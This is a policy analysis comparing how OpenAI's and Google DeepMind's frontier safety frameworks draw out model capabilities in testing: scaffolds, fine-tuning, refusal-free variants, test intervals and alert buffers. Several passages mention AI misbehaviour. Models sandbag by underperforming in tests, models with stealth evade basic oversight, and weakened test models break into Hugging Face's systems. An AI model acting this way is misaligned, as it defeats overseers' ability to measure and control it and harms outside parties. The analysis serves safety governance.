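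In one of the beta's two worked examples, OpenAI's Preparedness team discovers a much more effective way of prompting and forecasts that, with it, a model still in training will reach the critical level in cybersecurity within six months. The team asks for an urgent decision, and OpenAI stops developing the model until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI thus accepted that better elicitation alone could be a reason to halt a training run. Version 2 also has a procedure for urgent decisions but no example like this.

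An early summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI preparedness framework*, treats fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities as a step in every round of tests, so at least some readers took the fine-tuning as a firm commitment. Its author welcomed the framework but later withdrew most of the praise because the thresholds seemed too high. Even if testers draw out everything a model can do, a dangerous model can still pass if the threshold is too high.

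### A test at every doubling

OpenAI promised in the beta to test before, during and after training, as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change". This included testing whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after any major algorithmic breakthrough. If effective compute had risen a hundredfold, OpenAI's doubling rule would have required about six tests and Anthropic's fourfold rule would have required three, not counting Anthropic's quarterly tests.

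*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues for the shorter interval. It cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Another ability might conceivably emerge over a threefold increase or less. If it took a threefold increase, it could emerge entirely between two tests a factor of four apart, but testing at every doubling would put at least one test partway through. The essay concludes that OpenAI's plan would be wiser if the company could stick to it.

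The comparison leaves out Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer. OpenAI stated no buffer, so a model that tested just below a threshold could reach almost twice that level before the next test was due. OpenAI relied on forecasts instead, and its stronger safeguards applied if a model had reached a threshold or the company expected it to. This could work as well as a buffer, but if weak elicitation made a model's current score too low, a forecast based on that score would also be too low.

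### Version 2: what an attacker could extract

OpenAI replaced the beta on April 15, 2025. The new version dropped the low and medium levels and kept High and Critical. It also dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research subjects. Its three "Tracked Categories" were biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The elicitation passage in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) begins with a version of the realistic-attacker standard. Evaluations "are intended to approximate the full capability" that the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to release. "Full capability" is ambitious, but "intended to approximate" is a weaker commitment than the beta's statement that OpenAI "will be running" tests on fine-tuned versions. To show that OpenAI had broken the 2025 commitment, an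 outsider would have to prove what the company intended, which is much harder than proving that it had not run a test.

The standard also depends on who the adversary is. For biological weapons, the High threshold concerns help for "novice" actors with a basic technical background. Testers would need little effort to elicit only what such a novice could. However, OpenAI's next sentence suggests a stronger attacker, because there OpenAI aims at "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". A novice can also copy a jailbreak or scaffold that someone more skilled has published. Assuming the stronger attacker is therefore the more sensible reading, but the framework does not explicitly require it.

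The standard fits AI self-improvement poorly because no attacker is involved. A model reaches the High threshold in that category if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's own staff would draw out this ability, and they can fine-tune the model and build any software they like around it. If the test should match the user's access, it should include fine-tuning, but OpenAI describes its measures only in terms of people who misuse the model.

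The passage lists three techniques. One is to use the highest-capability system settings, which would include the longest reasoning time where a model offers a choice. This requirement is modest because a customer may be able to choose the same settings.

OpenAI also promises to test a version of the model with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", and adds that this may require a separate variant. This usually means a helpful-only model, but OpenAI defines the requirement by how often the model refuses, not by how it was trained. That makes it easier to check, since testers can count refusals. However, OpenAI does not say what rate is negligible, and a model that gives deliberately vague answers instead of refusing would meet the requirement.

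Finally, OpenAI says it will test with "the best presently-available scaffolds". This is considerably stronger than the beta, which mentioned language model programs only as an example of an enhancement, and the standard rises as scaffolds improve. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, does not mention repeated attempts, so in the hacking case, testers who did only what OpenAI describes would stop at 43, short of the alarm at 50.

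At the end of the passage, OpenAI writes that the measures "should be tailored depending on the level of expected access", for example by fine-tuning "if the weights will be released". Under version 2, OpenAI therefore fine-tunes a model if it expects attackers to be able to do so, whereas in the beta it fine-tuned to find out how dangerous a model could be.

Under version 2, a model needs High-standard security controls only if tests show that it has reached a High threshold. If OpenAI does not plan to release the weights, the testers can leave out fine-tuning for dangerous skills. The model might then score just below the threshold, even though a thief could push it over with further training. OpenAI would not have to apply the controls intended to stop that thief, and the reason is circular, because it had tested the model on the assumption that nobody would steal the weights. In the beta,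 OpenAI avoided this problem by basing its security on the rating of the fine-tuned model.

### A lower bound with no stated margin

OpenAI also regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in real use, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty in its assessments, watches for new techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

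This is the right way to interpret a test score, but OpenAI's decision rule does not fully follow from it. If a model's automated tests stay below their warning levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend no further action. Yet a lower bound of 43 does not show that the true figure is under 50. To infer that, OpenAI needs to estimate how much its testers missed, or set a warning level low enough to allow for it. OpenAI chooses its warning levels in advance to show that a model "may have reached" a threshold, which suggests some margin, but it does not say how much.

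OpenAI also addressed sandbagging, its term for a model underperforming in a test. OpenAI says it might respond by finding an elicitation approach that overcomes the problem or by using a "conservative upper bound" on what the model would have scored. The upper bound would supply the missing margin, but OpenAI does not commit to using it, and proposes it for models that behave differently in tests, not for cases where testers did not try hard enough.

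### Scalable Evaluations, Deep Dives and the missing interval

OpenAI divides its capability tests into two kinds. A Scalable Evaluation is an automated test that measures a proxy for a capability threshold. In biology, for example, the tests cover the stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions on how to fix problems in the laboratory. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a warning score fixed in advance. A Deep Dive gathers further evidence to check whether the automated tests are measuring the right thing, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model, outside evaluations or studies in a working laboratory.

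Every model the framework covers must go through the Scalable Evaluations before release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or recommend a Deep Dive. OpenAI mentions "periodic" Deep Dives but does not require one for each model.

Elicitation therefore matters most in the automated tests. If testers use a weak scaffold and the model scores badly, the experts who might have noticed the problem may never examine the model. Anthropic ran a similar risk with its simple first tests in 2023. OpenAI's staff have one remedy that its 2023 framework did not mention. They can ask for a summary of the test results and, if they think the company has broken the policy, raise a concern that OpenAI must track and appropriately investigate.

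The framework drops the beta's rule of testing after every doubling of effective compute and sets no other fixed interval. A planned release now triggers the tests. The framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, powerful agents it uses only internally, and existing models whose weights it releases or that it newly allows customers to fine-tune. OpenAI will choose a point during development for testing only "if justified by our forecasts and threat models".

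OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. This is a fair argument against relying on compute alone. Effective compute does in principle account for better methods, but OpenAI would have to estimate how much extra training each improvement was worth, and a model might improve sharply before it reached the next doubling. Testing each release avoids this problem for released models. It helps less with a model that spends months in training, and OpenAI could have kept the doubling rule for that period alongside the new one. Neither the announcement nor the framework's change log mentions that OpenAI dropped the doubling rule.

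OpenAI now promised less outside checking but more publication. It had said that third parties would audit its tests, but now promised independent evaluation only if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". It also promised to publish the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each major release. Readers should learn which tests OpenAI ran, but not necessarily which scaffold it used or how often the model refused.

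### Which models lost the promise of fine-tuning

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that version 2 no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. This is correct for most of the models OpenAI sells.

| How people can use the model | Beta | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the weights | Fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Fine-tuning given as an example of what testers should do |
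| Customers can fine-tune it through OpenAI's service | Fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Implied by the rule on expected access, but not stated |
| Customers can only prompt it and build tools | Fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | No promise of fine-tuning for skill |
| Only OpenAI's staff can use it | Fine-tuned for each kind of misuse | Not stated |

The promise still covers models with public weights, though the words "should" and "e.g." make it less firm than before. OpenAI did fine-tune its open-weight model gpt-oss for dangerous skills, in a study covered in a later section. The promise weakened most clearly for models that customers can reach only through ChatGPT or a similar service. OpenAI may still fine-tune such a model to stop it refusing, but it no longer promises to train it in the dangerous skill.

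The objection also applies to how OpenAI presented the change. In the announcement, OpenAI describes the new categories, thresholds and automated tests but does not mention fine-tuned models. In the framework's change log, it says it is providing "more detail on our capability elicitation approach" and "will consider a range of techniques". Both statements are accurate, but OpenAI does not say in either document that it had given up a firm promise. The word "consider" is also weaker than the wording of the passage that the change log summarises.

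The best answer to Adler in OpenAI's documents is the rule on expected access. A customer who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model, so a test of a fine-tuned version may show a danger that no customer could create. Fine-tuning a separate model for every danger also takes time, and OpenAI wanted tests that could keep up with frequent releases. On this view, the beta overstated the risk of hosted models, and version 2 corrects that.

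This answer deals with customers but not with thieves, and the risk of theft was one of METR's reasons for enhancing a model before testing it. Fine-tuning can also help testers detect whether a model is hiding an ability, since a model that improves greatly after a little training probably had most of the ability already. If a single test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, testing a fine-tuned version would give OpenAI some idea of how far above that bound the model might be. OpenAI could have addressed most of the concern about speed by using fine-tuning in its occasional Deep Dives but not in its automated tests.

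Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects more broadly that the framework covers only specific, named dangers that OpenAI can measure. The elicitation passage is limited in the same way, because its promise of a low-refusal model applies only to tests in the Tracked Categories. The beta required OpenAI to test a model fine-tuned for persuasion, but version 2 does not, even for a model that anyone can download.

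In the beta, OpenAI planned to repeat the same capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. In the change log, it called this approach "flawed" and said it would assess each safeguard separately instead. The hacking case shows the flaw. The model scores 5 with its refusals in place, but that score is weak evidence of whether a determined user could get around them. OpenAI suggests other checks, including having experts attack the safeguards and recording what resources they needed to succeed.

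### The Frontier Governance Framework: the caveat without the techniques

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies that framework's relevant parts. However, OpenAI names the new document as its official framework under California's law.

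OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the sentence about a lower bound almost unchanged, and keeps the automated tests, their warning levels and the use of experts to check the results. It omits the highest system settings, the low-refusal version, the best available scaffolds and fine-tuning as a way to test, and it does not describe the attacker whose effort OpenAI means to match. OpenAI promises "state-of-the-art evaluations", which could include all of the omitted methods.

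| | Beta (2023) | Version 2 (2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Tailored prompts; versions fine-tuned for each misuse, without safeguards | Highest settings; negligible refusals; best available scaffolds; fine-tuning depending on access | None named |
| Numbers for effort | None | None | None |
| Yardstick | The worst case OpenAI knows | The high end of what attackers are likely to do | "State-of-the-art evaluations" |
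| When tests fall due | More than a doubling of effective compute, or a major breakthrough | Each covered release; during development if forecasts justify it | Before release; a decision every six months on whether to update the report |
| If elicitation falls short | Nothing stated | Reassess evaluations "as needed" | Update the report if the case for the model no longer holds (models under the EU law) |

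California's law binds OpenAI to the new document, but the company's specific promises about refusals and scaffolds are in the other, voluntary one. A regulator could argue that the two should be read together, since OpenAI writes that they "together describe" its practices. But the regulator would find it easier to hold OpenAI to a technique if the company had named it in the framework it wrote for the law.

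OpenAI's treatment of uncertain results improved on version 2. It says it allows for "appropriate safety margins", and it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. If applied consistently, this practice would solve the problem of a model that scores 43 when the alarm is set at 50. But OpenAI does not promise to do this every time or say how large the margin is.

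OpenAI also writes that some evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability. This is compatible with treating scores as lower bounds only if the test is much easier than the dangerous task. If a model cannot complete the simplest steps of an attack, a better scaffold is unlikely to get it through the whole attack. But testers can conclude this only if they tried hard to get the model to complete those steps, a condition OpenAI leaves out.

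This document again includes a fixed interval, but for reports instead of tests. Every six months OpenAI will decide whether to update the report on each of its most capable models. It need not update a report if the model's abilities have not materially changed, and it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to find out. OpenAI's examples of reasons for an update do not include a better scaffold built by someone outside the company, which could make an unchanged model more dangerous.

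OpenAI also committed to publishing a changelog, with reasons for the changes, within 30 days of a material update to this framework. Under the same rule, it would have had to explain why it dropped fine-tuning and the doubling rule in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, if it counted these as material changes.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It said it needed stricter safeguards because its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had already replaced the part on elicitation in April 2025, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin both report that most of the framework dates from 2023.

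In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI says it wants the revised framework to bring together monitoring, alignment (training models to behave as intended) and security, and to cover training as well as release. It does not mention how hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities, or whether they will test fine-tuned versions again.

The rewrite will nevertheless affect elicitation, because thorough testing has itself become dangerous. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models in the Hugging Face incident had "reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks". Version 2 calls for low-refusal models with the best scaffolds, but its elicitation passage has no rule for containing such a model during the test.

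OpenAI has since added such rules outside the framework. It requires monitoring in every evaluation that gives tools to one of its more capable models, and estimates that this takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. Monitoring a thousand attempts at a set of tasks therefore takes about as much computing as running two hundred more. Evaluations of Astra must also take place in more isolated environments, and in August many Astra workloads were still on hold until OpenAI could move them there. A company that promises full elicitation now needs the means to do it safely, and these precautions may reduce how much testing it can do in the short run.

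Responsibility for the work is also less clear. In the beta, OpenAI made the Preparedness team responsible for designing and running the tests, but the decision-making rules in version 2 assign that team no duties. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI denies this and says that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement report to its head of safety. This arrangement could work well, but choosing a realistic attacker and deciding when a scaffold is good enough require judgement, and without a more specific policy the three groups could apply different standards.

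In version 2, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1 it placed Astra at that level, in a post that still linked to the April 2025 announcement when mentioning the framework. Four weeks later, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that OpenAI was working on a framework for the safety evidence it wants before continuing any major training run. This could be the revised Preparedness Framework or a separate document. On November 18, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards by stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release. OpenAI had apparently not published a successor to version 2 by early December, so the April 2025 passage remained its most detailed promise on elicitation.

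## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework: scaffolding as an aim

Google DeepMind has not promised in any of the four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework to train a model in a dangerous skill before testing it, as OpenAI did in the beta version of its Preparedness Framework, or to test a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Since version 2.0, the framework has stated that testers "seek" to give the model appropriate scaffolding. The main protection against abilities they miss is an early warning that should come before a model becomes dangerous.

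### Version 1.0: an alarm ahead of the threshold

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of the framework in May 2024, with seven Critical Capability Levels in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. It planned to use "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching one of these levels, and each set of evaluations would have a pass mark some way below the level itself. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) said the company would run the evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level.

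Google DeepMind was "aiming" to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large. If effective compute rose a hundredfold, Google DeepMind would test twice under this rule, Anthropic three times under its first policy, and OpenAI six times under its beta framework, not counting tests scheduled by time.

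In a footnote, Google DeepMind set the safety buffer equal to the interval between tests. It would choose tests that it was confident a model would pass before coming within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. For example, if the critical level is at 600 units of effective compute, a model should pass the tests by 100 units. A model tested at 99 units might fail them, but the next test would be due at 594 units, before the model reached the critical level.

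More generally, the alarm comes in time if G × E ≤ B, where G is the growth in effective compute between tests, E is the factor by which the tests understate the model's capabilities, and B is the buffer. With Anthropic's figures (4 × E ≤ 6), the tests could understate capabilities by a factor of up to 1.5. With Google DeepMind's (6 × E ≤ 6), E had to be 1, which means perfect elicitation. Google DeepMind could have allowed for imperfect elicitation by choosing easier tests. If it knew that its testers typically understated capabilities by a factor of two, it could pick tests that a fully elicited model would pass at a twelfth of the critical level.

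The two allowances could also combine, so that between tests a model grew almost sixfold and gained almost three months of better fine-tuning. Anthropic roughly estimated that improvements made after training yield a threefold gain per year. At that rate, those three months would take the model from 594 units to about 780. Google DeepMind did not say whether its buffer had to cover both kinds of progress at once.

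Version 1.0 has no instructions for preparing a model for a test. The closest thing is a footnote that counts among a model's capabilities those resulting from "any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding". Like Anthropic's 1% of training cost, this was part of a definition. Under that definition, a model that needed only a little foreseeable training to reach a critical level had already reached it, whether or not the testers had done that training. Google DeepMind listed elicitation under future work and said it was working to equip its evaluators with state-of-the-art techniques so that it would not underestimate its models.

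*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, an essay written the week before the Seoul summit, objects that the test intervals were only an aim and that the word "commit" never appears in the document. This is correct, though the company presented the framework as exploratory and did not expect to have it in place until early 2025. The essay also points out that Google DeepMind did not mention testing models again after release, as scaffolds and prompts improve. This is the more serious objection for elicitation, because a three-month interval is useful for catching better techniques only if the company also applies it to models already in use.

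### Version 2.0: "we seek to equip"

In version 2.0 of its framework, published in February 2025, Google DeepMind added that it would "seek to equip the model with appropriate scaffolding and other augmentations" when preparing it for tests. The aim was to make the tests more likely to also cover "systems that will likely be produced with the model".

"Seek" is about as weak as "aim". "Appropriate" lets the testers choose the scaffold, whereas OpenAI promised two months later to use the best one available. "Other augmentations" could include fine-tuning, repeated attempts or a search engine, but the framework does not require any of them.

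This standard is based on what people will probably build. Most people who build on Gemini are presumably making ordinary products such as coding assistants, so a criminal group's purpose-built hacking tool may count as unlikely and still be the system that matters most. On a more generous reading, "systems" includes whatever attackers are likely to build, which would come close to a realistic-attacker standard, but Google DeepMind did not say so in that passage. It came closer in the section on future work, where it wrote that its evaluators were getting better at estimating what different threat actors could achieve with its models, given a growing number of enhancements after training. That section described research in progress, and version 3.0 has no section on future work.

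In version 2.0, the company also deleted the footnote about foreseeable fine-tuning and scaffolding. This version was firmer than version 1.0 in that the company now said something about how it would run its tests. But the company no longer mentioned fine-tuning, and it referred to likely enhancements instead of "any reasonably foreseeable" ones.

Google DeepMind also dropped the numerical intervals. It now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional jump in capability. The pass mark became an "alert threshold", still meant to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests, but the company no longer stated how far below the critical level the threshold should be. It said it might test more often or move the threshold if fast progress made its safety buffer inadequate. In footnotes, it explained why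 it had removed the autonomy domain and the old scale of deployment safeguards, but it gave no reason in the document for dropping the sixfold and three-month figures.

Two other changes made the promise easier to keep. In version 1.0, the company "would" pause deployment or development if a model set off the alarm before safeguards were ready, or add protocols such as more precise tests. In version 2.0, a response plan "may" involve a pause. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. It did not limit this condition to expensive safeguards, so it could in principle have applied the condition to testing too. It removed the condition in version 3.0.

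### Version 3.0: the same sentence in a new process

In September 2025, Google DeepMind reorganised its risk assessment into three steps: identifying risks, analysing them, and deciding whether they are acceptable. The sentence about scaffolding appears unchanged in the analysis step.

The rules on when to test changed more. Google DeepMind now conducts a risk assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It also assesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is easier to check than the earlier "regularly", because outsiders can see when a model comes out. But the company relies partly on general benchmarks, in areas such as coding and reasoning, to decide whether a later version needs a full assessment. These benchmarks could miss an improvement in a narrow dangerous skill, and they would not detect a better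 scaffold that someone else had built for an unchanged model. The company relies on monitoring after release to find such scaffolds.

In a note in version 3.0, Google DeepMind wrote that outsiders may work much harder to elicit a model's abilities than the company does when it assesses risk, so its evaluations had to be conservative. It made an exception for machine learning research, because it did not expect anyone to work harder than it does to elicit abilities in that area. To judge whether a model has reached the critical capability levels for machine learning research, it may therefore consider how much its models have sped up its own work as well as their test scores.

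The exception is sensible. Researchers who use a model every day in their work have a strong incentive to get the most out of it and can build whatever tools they like, so real use will often reveal more than a test, though it does so later. The lower of the two critical levels used to cover a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. In version 3.0, it covers only a model that "has been used" to do so. A new model that could speed up research but hasn't yet done so is therefore below that level, and any advance notice has to come from the alert threshold.

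### Version 3.1: thinking time and specific threats

Google DeepMind rewrote the sentence for version 3.1, published in April 2026. The company now seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" when it assesses the systems that people will likely produce with the model, based on the threats and risk scenarios it has identified for each level.

Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while working on a task. More of it lets the model reason for longer or make more attempts. In the invented hacking case, it could allow the ten attempts per task that raised the score from 43 to about 60. The reference to specific threats also improves the standard for testing. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the scenarios involve "low to medium resourced actors", so the testers should now think about what such people would build.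 But Google DeepMind kept the verb "seek" and the word "appropriate", and did not say how much computing power is enough. None of the six changes in its change log mentions the new wording, although one refers generally to more detail on risk management.

The document mentions fine-tuning only as a safeguard, meaning training that makes a model safer. No version mentions a helpful-only model or discusses the possibility that refusals could hide an ability from testers. The closest passage says that the first stage of assessment is to consider what a model could contribute to a risk "without appropriate mitigations". Since Google DeepMind counts safety training as a mitigation, this implies that testers should look past refusals. They could do that by testing a helpful-only model, rewording the questions or estimating, but Google DeepMind does not say which.

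Google DeepMind's framework has the same problem with theft as version 2 of OpenAI's. Google DeepMind recognises that anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the model's safeguards, and it recommends stronger security for models that reach a critical level, but it does not say that testers should do to the model what a thief could.

| | Version 1.0 (May 2024) | Version 2.0 (February 2025) | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) |
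|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Fine-tuning and scaffolding, in a definition only | Scaffolding, "other augmentations" | As in 2.0 | Scaffolding, inference compute, "other augmentations" |
| Verb for preparing the model | None | "Seek" | "Seek" | "Seek" |
| Yardstick | Any reasonably foreseeable enhancement | Systems people will likely produce | As in 2.0 | Likely systems, given specific threats |
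| When tests fall due | Aim: sixfold rise in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning progress | "Regularly" | First outside release; later versions with material gains | First outside release; later versions whose gains could undermine the case for acceptable risk |
| Size of safety buffer | Sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| If elicitation falls short | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |

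Version 3.1 was still the newest edition listed on September 23, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google DeepMind had apparently not replaced it by early December.

### What happens after the alarm

In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind let only the alert threshold for machine learning research depend on evidence other than test scores. In version 3.1, the threshold for any critical level may also draw on expert assessments and other information. This may lead to better decisions, since experts can notice flaws in a test. But an outsider who knows a model's score may no longer be able to tell whether the model reached the threshold.

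Crossing an alert threshold does not by itself mean that a model needs new safeguards. Google DeepMind first assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts "as needed", and then draws up a response plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records a case under the thresholds of version 2.0 in which a model crossed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but, in the company's judgement, had not reached the critical level. The alert worked as designed, but the reliability of that judgement depends on how hard the testers tried to elicit the capability in the follow-up.

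Suppose that in the hacking case the critical level is 50 tasks and the alert threshold is 40. Testers remove refusals and add tools but allow only one attempt per task, and the model scores 43. This triggers the alert, but a hacker who made ten attempts at each task would already solve about 60. If the follow-up analysts also allow only one attempt, they may conclude that the model is still seven tasks short of the critical level. An early alert gives the company a second chance to find what the first test missed, but the company will waste that chance if it uses the same methods again.

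Version 3.1 also changed what the company may do when it decides that an alert was premature. Under versions 2.0 and 3.0, if a model was still quite distant from the critical level, the response plan might add further capability assessments. Under version 3.1, the plan may include "updating the alert threshold" so that the buffer remains appropriate. This can be reasonable, because a model may pass an easy test without being able to do anything dangerous in practice, and an alert that is always triggered is useless. But raising the threshold makes the buffer smaller, and a company that has under-elicited the model will be too ready to conclude that a smaller buffer is safe.

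### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in version 3.1 for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". An update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes them as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. One of the two levels concerns weapons and applies to the same low- to medium-resourced actors as the corresponding critical level. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to work out and use details of its situation.

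An alert threshold prompts an investigation, but when a model reaches the tracked level for weapons, the company must apply proportionate safeguards, assess the remaining risk and find it acceptable before release. This could make up for some weak elicitation, because a model that has reached the critical level but shows only the tracked level in tests will still have some safeguards.

That protection is weaker than at the critical level. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk enough, only for critical levels, and recommends no specific security level for tracked ones. Testers look for signs that a model is near a tracked level, but only critical levels have alert thresholds. Google DeepMind sets no tracked level for hacking or manipulation, so if testers underestimate a model's hacking skills, only the alert threshold can catch it.

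By contrast, a model reaches the tracked level for stealth if its abilities mean the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. Weak evidence should therefore favour more caution, as in version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind used nearly the same definition for a critical level in versions 2.0 and 3.0, but in version 3.0 it called that level illustrative and attached no rule about acceptable risk to it. The definition now carries greater obligations, despite its lower label. A model with these abilities might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which Google DeepMind does not discuss in the framework. Testers who take a low score at face value could wrongly think they had ruled out the danger.

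### Can a buffer replace elicitation?

The note in version 3.0 about outsiders' greater effort, which Google DeepMind kept in version 3.1, is the start of a good argument for early alarms. No company can try everything that the rest of the world will try, and some important techniques do not exist yet, so testers who copy current attackers may miss scaffolds developed later. An early alarm leaves a margin for both known and unknown techniques. It also takes less work than fine-tuning a separate model for each danger, and a false alarm usually leads only to further analysis.

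Early warning tests can also be less sensitive to the quality of elicitation. A tester has to give a model every advantage to find out whether it can carry out a whole cyberattack, but testing whether it can complete the opening steps is much easier. Dragan and colleagues mention research at the company on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails. Such a measure could let testers learn from a near miss without first finding the prompt or tool that would let the model succeed.

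Yet a buffer cannot be relied on to cover a gap when the size of both is unknown. Google DeepMind once published values for B and G in the earlier formula but did not account for E, and it now publishes none of the three. The little it says about the buffer's size is not reassuring, since the glossary to version 3.1 describes alert thresholds as "marginally" earlier than the critical levels.

Google DeepMind also uses the buffer to allow for progress between assessments because, according to the glossary, capabilities advance quickly and a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. If that progress uses up the whole margin, none is left for abilities the testers failed to elicit. Google DeepMind says it may adjust the thresholds if the rate of progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it does not say it would do so after learning that its scaffolds were poor.

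Even a large buffer may not solve the problem of refusals. A lower alert threshold can compensate for a score reduced by a weak scaffold. But a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero on the easy questions as well as the hard ones, so its score does not indicate how near it is to the critical level, and making the test easier does not help.

Early alarms are therefore a reasonable way to allow for imperfect scaffolds, but a poor substitute for testing a model without refusals. They would be more convincing if Google DeepMind occasionally fine-tuned a model for a dangerous skill, measured how much its score rose, and set the buffer to match. This would also give it an estimate of E.

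### Commentary on version 3.1

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research organisation GovAI, judges the update an improvement overall. The author welcomes the tracked levels because they introduce risk management before harm becomes severe, and suggests that other companies consider similar levels. The author also approves of the higher security standard for dangerous models, which extends the earlier level's protection to cover insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Better security makes under-elicitation somewhat less dangerous because fewer people can steal a model and retrain it. However, Google DeepMind recommends the standard only once a model has reached a critical level.

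Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind does not appear to have written a separate framework to satisfy the law, which the author tentatively welcomes. One odd result is that OpenAI's firmer elicitation promises, about refusals and scaffolds, are in a voluntary document, while Google DeepMind's hedged sentence is in its only framework. Because that sentence is hedged, a regulator would have great difficulty showing that Google DeepMind had broken its promise.

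The commentary does not discuss the sentence on scaffolding, though several of its criticisms apply to that sentence. The author finds the tracked level for stealth vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show that a model had reached it. The line between significant and severe harm from weapons is also unexplained. If testers cannot tell which of two levels a score belongs to, better elicitation will not resolve that uncertainty.

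The author mainly objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind does not say when it will involve outside experts, what information they will receive, who can block a release or what happens when its own teams disagree. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that could review a response plan, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function". Readers of the framework cannot find out who decides whether a scaffold was "appropriate".

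Google DeepMind also does not promise in the framework to publish how it prepared a model for its tests. It aims to give governments relevant information, possibly including details of the test design, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This would not cover cases where poor elicitation hides the danger, because the company would then believe it had nothing to report. In practice, the company discloses more than it has promised, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation.

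## The three frameworks compared, and the dispute over fixed rules and judgement

In December 2026, OpenAI had made the most specific commitments about how to elicit a model's capabilities, and Anthropic had made the broadest commitment to explain its tests afterwards. Google DeepMind had committed to little of either. The table covers each company's main framework and leaves out OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, in which the company names no elicitation technique.

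| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a dangerous skill | Not mentioned | An example of what to do if the weights will be public | Not mentioned; "other augmentations" could include it |
| Scaffolding | Not mentioned | The best available | "Appropriate" scaffolding, as an aim |
| Helpful-only model | Not mentioned | A version that hardly ever refuses | Not mentioned |
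| Interval | None for tests; a report every three to six months | None; tests before each covered release | None; tests before the first outside release and after material gains |
| Yardstick | "Significant effort" | The high end of what attackers are likely to do | Systems people will likely build, given specific threats |
| Disclosure | How it evaluates risks, with results for each model covered | Scope of testing and capability evaluations for each major release | No promise to the public; details to governments in some cases |

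Two exemptions in the frameworks also affect elicitation. If OpenAI has found that a model is below the High level, it ordinarily requires no extra safety measures for models that it fine-tunes or distils (trains to imitate the larger model) from that one, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. A weak test of the first model can therefore also exempt the models derived from it. Google DeepMind may skip its assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if it would accept the risk even if the model had reached a critical level. This exemption is safer because it does not depend on the quality of an earlier test.

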